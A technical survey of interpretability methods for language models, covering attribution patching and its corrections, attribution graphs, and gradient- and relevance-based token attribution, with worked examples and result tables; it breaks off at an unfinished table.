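Activation patching needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair in which one prompt names the city Barcelona and the other Beijing, and both then ask for the country. The first is the clean prompt, with the answer "Spain", and the second supplies replacement activations. A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites one activation $n$ with its value from the other prompt, and lets the model recompute everything that depends on it. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the other, the effect is

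$$I(n)=\mathcal L\big(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-\mathcal L(x).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the single-token loss on "Spain". If a head's output at "Barcelona" carries the identity of the city, replacing that output should raise this loss. Other researchers measure the log-probability of the right answer, or the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Both are also measures of a single prediction.

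The same head at two positions counts as two activations, and testing each one takes a separate forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a model from 2022, has 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### The first-order estimate

Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper method in a blog post, *Attribution Patching* (2023), although researchers had earlier used similar formulas to prune networks. Let $\delta=n(x')-n(x)$ be the change in the activation. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

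$$I(n)=\delta\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to $n$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\hat I(n)=\delta\cdot\partial\mathcal L/\partial n$.

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every $n(x)$, and one on the other prompt gives every $n(x')$. A backward pass from the clean prompt's loss then gives every gradient. The estimate for each component at each position is the dot product of $n(x') - n(x)$ with the gradient there. If a head's output at "Barcelona" is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the other, and the gradient there is (−0.5, 0.1), the estimate is (−2)(−0.5) + (2)(0.1) = 1.2, so replacing this output should raise the loss by about 1.2. For GPT2-xl and the Messi prompt, three passes would replace 4,992 runs.

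Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. They scored each edge by multiplying the change in the first component's output by the gradient at the second one's input, then kept the edges with the highest scores. These edges form a circuit, a small part of the model that should be enough to perform a task. On three tasks, the method was better overall than ACDC, which actually patches the edges, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

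This happened even though the estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$) and were about twice as large. Separating important edges from unimportant ones requires much less accuracy than measuring their effects. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept improved the result further.

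The choice of measure can also make the method fail. ACDC often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and the original predictions, which is zero before any patch and never negative. The divergence is therefore at its minimum on the unpatched run, so all its gradients are zero and attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for every component. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as score differences.

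### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, which affect the prediction only through the score path. When a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that position is the logistic function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the position's score relative to the other positions.

Suppose the score is 5, so the attention weight is $\sigma(5)=0.993$, and the patch lowers the score by 10. The weight falls to $\sigma(-5)=0.007$, a change of −0.987. The slope of the logistic function at 5 is $0.993\times0.007=0.0066$, so the gradient estimate of the change is only −0.066, about 15 times too small. If the score starts at 0 instead, where the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, the gradient overestimates the effect of the same patch. The estimate is −2.5, although the weight can't fall by more than 0.5.

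Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For a patched query, the estimate is

$$\hat I(n)=\sum_k\big(a_k^{\text{patched}}-a_k\big)\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_k},$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$. A key needs the same sum for every later position that can attend to it. In the example, the change in the weight is now exactly −0.987, and any remaining error comes from later steps. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

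### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the loss directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose that patching a component raises the loss by 1.00 directly, and that a later layer's response lowers it by 0.90, so the true effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. The 10% error in one part makes the total ten times too small because the gradients returning along the two paths nearly cancel.

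AtP\* deals with this through a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the component is in a model with 12 layers and only one later layer responds to it. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The total is 1.10, which GradDrop divides by 11 rather than 12 because the component's own layer never contributes. The result, 0.10, matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but GradDrop just has to rank the component high enough for someone to test it.

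In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three especially large misses among the MLP neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between two indirect paths may explain the miss. Such cancellation could also occur for any component at an earlier position, since only components at the last position have a direct effect on the scored prediction.

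Kramár and colleagues compared methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the most important components, including those used to check each candidate with a real patch. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* usually did better still. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For MLP neurons in that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching.

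Their comparison tests only the order of the estimates, not their sizes, and it can't rule out that AtP\* misses an important component. They therefore patch random groups of the low-ranked components and use the results to calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Instead of relying on the gradient at the starting point, integrated gradients averages it along the way from the old activation to the new one. For a single component in a smooth model, this is exact:

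$$I(n)=\int_0^1\delta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(n+t\delta)\,dt .$$

In practice, researchers average over a few points. The table shows the results of several such methods for the attention weight that falls from 0.993 to 0.007. It includes second-order estimates, which add the Hessian term of the Taylor expansion.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.066 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −2.500 |
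| Average of five gradients along the path | −0.991 |
| Second-order estimate, one step | −0.394 |
| Second-order estimate, five steps | −0.994 |
| True change | −0.987 |

A single gradient at the midpoint does badly here, but it can be very accurate where the model is less curved. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) replaced the final hidden state at the last position, after which only the last normalisation and the decoding matrix remain. In 13 models, the midpoint estimate of the average effect was typically within 4% of the true value. When they used every pair of prompts in both directions, gradients at the starting points gave errors about twice as large and almost always of the opposite sign. This is because using a pair in both directions averages the gradients at the two ends, which is the trapezoid rule, and its leading error is minus twice that of the midpoint rule.

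Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own path. A common shortcut is to move all components at once, so that one backward pass per step covers all of them. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, credits Hanna and colleagues with adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching, which gave circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) likewise applies every patch partially at each step. With this shortcut, however, each component's gradient is computed while all the others have changed too, so the result no longer measures that component's effect on its own.

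Good estimates for single components also don't guarantee a good circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70m continues ambiguous sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". They used integrated gradients on features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A faithfulness of 1 would mean the selected features reproduce the full model's preference between two continuations. Their circuits scored 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for another, so important features were missing.

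### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, restore the second-order term that attribution patching drops. They differentiate the gradient's dot product with $\delta$, which gives $H\delta$ in one more backward pass without computing the full Hessian $H$. The correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. When the patch is large, they split it into $K$ steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

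They tested this on attention heads in three tasks, using the log-probability of the right token. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the patch comes from a prompt with the names swapped. The other two tasks are recalling facts and naming a year later than a given one, with a random token inserted into the second prompt. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

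| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

For the two largest models, integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. On the name task, the correction removes most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M the patches are so large that a single step makes the estimate worse.

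On the factual task, most of the error remains, even though both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In Gemma-2-2B, they agree to within 0.1 points but are still about 41% off. In Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five barely changes the error. Missing curvature therefore probably isn't the main problem on these prompts.

To find unreliable estimates without patching, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were not off by that much. In one successful case, a GPT-2 head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching had a ratio of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

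### Whether normalisation causes the errors

Normalisation is an obvious possible cause of error in these estimates. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the hidden state, and patching the whole residual stream at one position can change that state a lot. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. One layer at a time, they replaced LayerNorm's division by the size of each hidden state with division by a constant. The largest model's loss rose by about 0.03.

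They then patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts from the name task. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy for just as long but kept its LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

Removing LayerNorm did fix a simpler estimate, which covers only a head's direct effect on the scores. Its average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and zero without LayerNorm. The errors of attribution patching must therefore come mostly from how attention and MLP layers respond to the patch, at least in this small model. Zhang and Wang reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's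 response, and that a correction based on the neuron's curvature made the estimates far worse.

### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

Another way to correct the estimates is to measure some of their errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components, chosen to include large and small estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates.

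They tested Guided-AP on MLP neurons with 256 exact measurements per layer. The baseline spent the same computing time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the name task, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B the reductions were 14 to 18%. The correction needs a representative sample. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction usually made the estimates worse.

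Because errors also recur across prompts, a researcher can measure a component's average error on some prompts and add it to the component's average estimate on others. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the error of average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79%, without any patching on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Calibration covered each head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and the head's error can be different on other prompts.

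Unlike second-order corrections, calibration can correct an error whatever its cause, as long as the error is consistent. That may be why it did so well on factual recall, where second-order corrections helped little. The two studies patched different models and measured error differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### What is lost when scores are summed over positions

Attribution patching gives a separate score for every position, but many circuit studies sum these scores over positions. The Mamba study, for example, does this before ranking the edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with summing. Positive and negative scores cancel, and small scores at many positions can add up to more than a large score at one. Suppose one edge scores +5 at "Messi" and −5 at "for", another scores +3 at "Messi"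 and 0 elsewhere, and a third scores +1 at all four words. The sums are 0, 3 and 4, so the edges rank in the reverse order of their strongest effect at any one position.

To see how often this happens, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the name task in different ways. Compared with summing each edge's absolute scores over positions, summing the signed scores changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, and using the largest absolute score changed 17.5%. Rankings made in the same way from different samples of the data differed by only about 4%.

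Their own method keeps positions apart and adds edges between them. An attention head at position $j$ has three kinds of incoming edge: one from each value it can read, one from each key, and one from its own query. To score an edge, they replace that one vector with its value from the other prompt, recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change in the output by the gradient there:

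$$\hat I=(y_j^{*}-y_j)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_j},$$

where $M$ is the measure of the prediction, $y_j$ the head's output and $y_j^*$ the recomputed one. The value edges follow the value path, and the key and query edges the score path. Because the method recomputes the softmax, it also avoids the error from saturated attention within that head.

GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, the position-aware circuits had far fewer edges than ordinary ones and reproduced the model's answers about as well. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a method that ignores positions has to include an edge at every position or at none.

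Positions are harder to compare across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues used a language model to divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year. The circuits improved when they also told the model which tokens had a large product of embedding and gradient. It then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as human researchers had done. The method still sums the signed scores within each span, so positive and negative scores can cancel.

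A method can also find a good circuit without accurately estimating the effect of each component. Its rank on MIB, a benchmark from 2025, is a poor guide to that accuracy because MIB tests how well the selected edges reproduce a behaviour together. Attribution methods and learned masks found the best circuits when Mueller and colleagues introduced the benchmark. GIM, the method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, changes the backward step through the softmax and is designed to do well on this kind of test. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's errors on individual heads were larger than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Second-order corrections, by contrast, improved both the scores of individual heads and MIB's measures of the circuit.

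### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

An attribution graph avoids most of these approximation errors by first simplifying the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which introduced the method, replaces the MLP layers with a trained substitute whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. It adds a correction to keep the output on the prompt the same, then freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt.

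With these frozen, each feature's input depends linearly on the active features before it. Multiplying an earlier feature's activation by the gradient of that input therefore gives the feature's exact contribution to it, with no Taylor error. The graph has a node for every active feature at each position and an edge for each contribution. Edges can connect different positions through the value path.

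But the score path is missing. For "Lionel Messi plays for", a graph could show that a feature at "Messi" reaches "for" through attention and raises the score of "Barcelona", but not why the heads at "for" attended to "Messi".

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of an activation patch's effect depends on changes in attention. They replaced the whole hidden state at one position in a sentence and one layer, first normally and then with all later attention weights frozen. Over 18,221 combinations of position and layer, in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, the patches with frozen attention kept 90% of the summed effect, so most of the effect didn't require heads to change where they attended.

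This result is encouraging for attribution graphs, but the test didn't evaluate them directly. The models were small, and many of the sentence pairs differed in only a word or two, so there was little to make the heads' attention patterns change. Attention's positive and negative contributions to the effect at different places may also offset each other. Even if freezing the attention weights hardly changes the effect of a patch, those weights still depend on queries and keys that the graph leaves unexplained.

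Attention mattered more when Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced only the part of a hidden state along a direction they had trained to change the answer as much as possible. Freezing attention then removed 0.39 of the summed effect. Replacing the part along such a direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole state. For example, if the two prompts' states differ by $\Delta=(1,0)$ and the gradient is $w=(1,1)$, replacing the whole state changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta=1$. Replacing only the part along a unit vector $d$ changes it by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$, which is 1.207 when $d$ lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. Replacing the rest of the state changes it by −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1.

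In one set of movie reviews, replacing the whole state at a verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer by 9% of the full difference between the two prompts. Intervening along a trained direction at the same place moved it by 86%, and freezing attention removed nearly all of the extra effect. An attribution graph of the original prompt would miss this effect, because the intervention works by making later heads attend more to the verb.

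## What gradients say about which input tokens mattered

Attribution patching scores a model's components, but people who use language models more often want to know which words in a prompt led to an answer. One backward pass gives a gradient for every input embedding, and several methods turn these gradients into a score for each token. The methods often rank tokens differently because they estimate the effects of different changes to the input.

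### Gradient size and gradient times input

Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $z$ the model's score for one target token. The gradient norm $\|\nabla_{e_i}z\|$ measures how sensitive $z$ is to small changes in $e_i$. Summing these norms over positions doesn't give any quantity of interest.

Gradient times input, $e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}z$, estimates how much $z$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Added over all tokens, it gives the rate at which $z$ changes when all embeddings grow in proportion:

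$$\sum_i e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}z=\frac{d}{dt}\,z(te_1,\dots,te_n)\Big|_{t=1}.$$

In a linear model without biases, this rate equals $z$, so the token scores divide $z$ among the tokens. This does not hold in models with attention or normalisation. If the inputs to an attention layer double, the values double, but the attention scores quadruple because each is the product of a query and a key. In the earlier three-token example, the head's output times the upstream gradient is −0.9, which is what the values alone contribute to the sum. The attention scores add about 2.15, so the total is 1.25 and has the wrong sign.

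Just below the final normalisation, gradient times value is zero for the reason given earlier, even if $z$ is 20. The sum of gradient times value over the input embeddings can therefore be far from $z$.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients restores the sum when its path runs from a baseline input $e'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}z\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=z(e)-z(e').$$

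The scores divide the difference between the prompt and a baseline, such as all zeros or a repeated padding token, so they can change a lot with the choice of baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with $z$ at the output and divides it among each layer's inputs in turn. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer are meant to add up to the target's score. In a linear layer with weights $W$, input $x_i$ receives

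$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_kx_kW_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input times a modified gradient, so it takes only one backward pass.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method to attention. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half the relevance of their product. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the attention scores:

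$$R_{s_{ji}}=s_{ji}\Big(R_{a_{ji}}-a_{ji}\sum_kR_{a_{jk}}\Big).$$

This step doesn't always preserve the total relevance. If all the scores are equal, the relevances on the left add up to zero, regardless of how much relevance arrived. An older variant, CP-LRP, avoids the step by giving all the relevance to the values, so it leaves out the score path, as attribution graphs do.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product $x_1x_2x_3$ to show another weakness of LRP. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. The table adds the other methods to this example.

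| Method | $x_1=2$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_3=4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

LRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, although the order doesn't change the function. The last row shows why scores with the correct sum may not match the effects of removal. Removing any one input reduces the output to zero, so the three effects add up to three times the output.

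Later work has made LRP easier to apply. For example, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that uses the graph of operations already recorded by automatic differentiation.

### Scoring the whole prediction

All these methods explain the score of one token. *Jacobian Scopes* generalises the gradient norm to other properties of a prediction. If $y$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, the influence of token $i$ is

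$$\Big\|v^\top\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i}\Big\|,$$

where the vector $v$ selects the property. Setting $v$ to the target's row of the decoding matrix gives the ordinary gradient norm, which the paper calls Semantic Scope. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself and finds the tokens that most affect its length, which controls how sharply peaked the prediction is.

Fisher Scope finds tokens that change the probabilities as a whole. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction has a gradient of zero, so the method uses its curvature with respect to $y$:

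$$F=W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W .$$

Here $W$ is the decoding matrix, and $v$ is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. That direction accounts for only about 37% of the total sensitivity in Llama-3.2 1B, but using 256 directions hardly improved the results. As with other gradient norms, adding the influences together doesn't give a meaningful total.

### What deletion tests find

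The usual test of token scores is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the prediction's probability falls. *Jacobian Scopes* runs this test on six models, using 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on distant context, and 1,000 from a German–English translation set. The loss is on one token, and the table summarizes the drop in that token's log-probability after deleting the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens. More negative numbers are better. Deleted embeddings are replaced with zeros in the first three columns and with a padding token in the last.

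| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Gradient norm | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 | −0.48 |
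| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 | −0.46 |

All the methods find tokens that matter far more than random ones. On Llama, the plain gradient norm does almost as well as the new Scopes. The paper reports that the best Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the best Scope was chosen from three and the best baseline from only two, using the same passages as the comparisons.

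The Gemma results also depend on what replaces the deleted embeddings. Integrated gradients did best when zeros replaced them, but lost that lead when padding did. The method also uses zeros as the baseline from which it integrates. Sharing a baseline with the test may give a method an advantage that has little to do with how well it explains the original prediction.

The zero baseline also causes problems. Llama's gradients near this baseline were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, probably because of attention sinks. At intermediate points between the baseline and the input, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Averaging the gradients along this path then hid "Columbia", the word that had best explained a prediction of "liberal".

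In another experiment, integrated gradients did much better than gradient times input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers when given only the tokens a method ranks highest and when those tokens are masked. On SQuAD reading questions, the difference was 61.6 points for integrated gradients and 29.2 for gradient times input. *Jacobian Scopes* uses different tasks and models. It also takes the length of the elementwise product of gradient and input, which discards the sign and loses the sum rule, so its results don't rule out the signed versions.

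### Deleting one token or many

You et al. measured how closely the scores match the effect of removing each token on its own. They used BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). The table gives the correlation between the scores and the removal effects, and the gap between deleting the least important tokens first and deleting the most important first. Higher is better for both.

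| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP matched the effects of removing single tokens much better than AttnLRP did on short sentences, which suggests that AttnLRP's rules for the attention weights introduce errors. The improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers.

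On the long reviews, both LRP variants had about twice the deletion gap of the true removal effects. This can happen because the deletion test removes many tokens together. If a review calls a film "awful" and "terrible", removing either word alone may barely affect the prediction, while removing both changes it. A method can therefore be good at finding groups of important tokens but poor at estimating the effect of each token on its own.

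*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this difference explicit by defining faithfulness relative to a chosen set of input changes. It also requires the changed inputs to resemble the training data. Deleting tokens may not meet this requirement, since it can produce text unlike any in that data.

When a test uses scores as the probabilities of keeping tokens, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the input and may look more faithful for that reason alone, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). Deleting a fixed share of tokens, as *Jacobian Scopes* does, avoids this problem.

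### Long contexts and reasoning

In long contexts, researchers often score whole passages. *TracLLM* (2025) includes a baseline that sums the gradient norms of all the tokens in a passage, and reports that this sum is noisy. The sum also favours longer passages, because norms are never negative. Signed scores are easier to add because positive and negative values can cancel.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes signed scores that add up to a measured change. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the tokens under study replaced by the end-of-sequence token. The backward pass uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the original input. In the earlier example, where an attention score falls from 5 to −5, the average slope is 0.0987 and the slope at the original input is 0.0066. Multiplying the average slope by the change in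 score gives the exact change in the attention weight.

Their target is the summed log-probability of a whole stored response, including its reasoning, rather than the loss on a single token. The table covers Qwen3-8B. The deletion score is the area under the curve as the test masks prompt tokens, so lower is better. Recall is the share of the relevant text found in the top 10% of tokens. FlashTrace is a 2026 method that traces importance back through the response.

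| Task and measure | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, deletion | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA, multi-step questions, deletion | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Retrieving two keys, deletion | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieving two keys, recall | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Retrieving eight keys, deletion | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Retrieving eight keys, recall | 7.6% | 7.7% | 13.6% |

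DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, but the test replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that the method uses as its reference. The recall figures don't have this problem, but with eight keys, even the best method barely beat the roughly 10% recall expected from picking a tenth of the tokens at random.

DeltaTrace's division also isn't the only one that gives an exact sum. It splits the joint effect of two changing factors equally between them. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, with a reference of zero, it therefore gives the same scores as LRP, and these depend on the order of multiplication.

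Reasoning creates another difficulty. Suppose a model copies a number from the prompt into its reasoning and later uses the copy in its answer. With the reasoning held fixed, the gradient from the answer may go mostly to the copy and hardly reach the number in the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score every generated sentence against all the text before it and then follow these scores back to the prompt. These graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs of a model's internal features. If $A$ holds the scores, with negative ones set to zero and each row scaled to add up to 1, the total influence is

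$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

If 0.9 of the credit for an answer goes to a reasoning step and 0.1 to prompt sentence B, and all of the step's credit passes back to sentence A, then A receives 0.9 and B 0.1. Counting only direct credit would give A zero.

On multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, using the graph lowered the deletion score of integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412. Masking each sentence and measuring the effect gave lower scores, 0.341 without the graph and 0.307 with it. On 250 to 500 maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, the graph improved coverage of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. Because negative scores are set to zero, the graph can't show that a sentence made an answer less likely.

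### Credit at a position and credit for its token

Hidden states in the middle layers already mix in earlier tokens, so credit at the position of "Messi" may belong partly to "Lionel". Suppose the hidden state at "Messi" is 40% "Lionel" and 60% "Messi", and the hidden state at "for" later takes half its content from the one at "Messi". Then 20% of the hidden state at "for" comes from "Lionel" and 30% from "Messi" by this route.

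Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, track this mixing with a method called ALTI. With the attention weights and normalisation factors held fixed, the output $y_i$ of an attention block is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one from each position, plus a constant. ALTI gives position $j$ a larger share the closer its vector is to the output:

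$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)} .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If two positions contribute (5, 3) and (0, −3), the output is (5, 0) and the first position's share is 1. If shares depended only on the lengths of the contributions, the second position would get about a third, although it only cancels part of the first. Multiplying the matrices of shares from all layers gives each input token's share of a final hidden state, and these shares add up to 1.

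ALTI beat the gradient methods in every deletion test on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends it to translation models, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes measuring context mixing by setting value vectors to zero instead. In more recent tests on Qwen3-8B by Liang and colleagues, Information Flow Routes, a related method from 2024, had a better deletion score than AttnLRP on all 13 tasks, though DeltaTrace beat Information Flow Routes on 11.

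ALTI's shares describe what a hidden state contains but don't show which parts a prediction uses. The formula doesn't involve the target, so "Barcelona" and "Paris" would get the same explanation as targets. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which don't mix positions but can amplify or erase what a position contains.

Gradients at the input embeddings avoid the mixing problem because nothing has mixed yet, but they don't separate a token's meaning from its role in the computation. If a model gathers a sentence's content at the full stop, deleting the full stop may also remove the place where later positions would have read that content, so a large effect doesn't mean the full stop itself was informative.

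Position encodings can receive credit too, but ordinary LRP loses it, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP*. If a model adds a position vector to each embedding, they split the relevance of each entry between the token and the position in proportion to what each contributed. If the token contributed 3 to an entry, the position contributed 1, and the entry's relevance is 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. For models with RoPE, they assign the relevance of the rotated queries and keys to the rotation.

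On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, AttnLRP scored 0.365 on a measure of how well the top tokens preserve the answer. Adding this positional relevance raised the score to 0.377, and positional relevance alone scored 0.374. But in RoPE models, a rotated query or key also contains the token's content, so the method doesn't cleanly separate position from meaning. Its good results may come partly from giving more weight to the score path.

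### When every prompt has the same profile

If the first and last tokens have large gradients in nearly every prompt, a heat map will highlight them whatever the text is about. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this kind of bias by training BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance level, and no position should have mattered more than another. Yet the plain gradient in ModernBERT was strongly biased toward the first token. The integrated gradients method spread its top scores more evenly across positions but was biased toward full stops over commas.

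A classifier that has learned nothing useful may still respond more strongly to one position, so part of this bias could accurately reflect the model. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so some of the bias must come from the methods. The experiment doesn't cover models that generate text.

An obvious correction is to compare each score with the average at that position:

| | First token | Token in the middle | Last token |
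|---|---|---|---|
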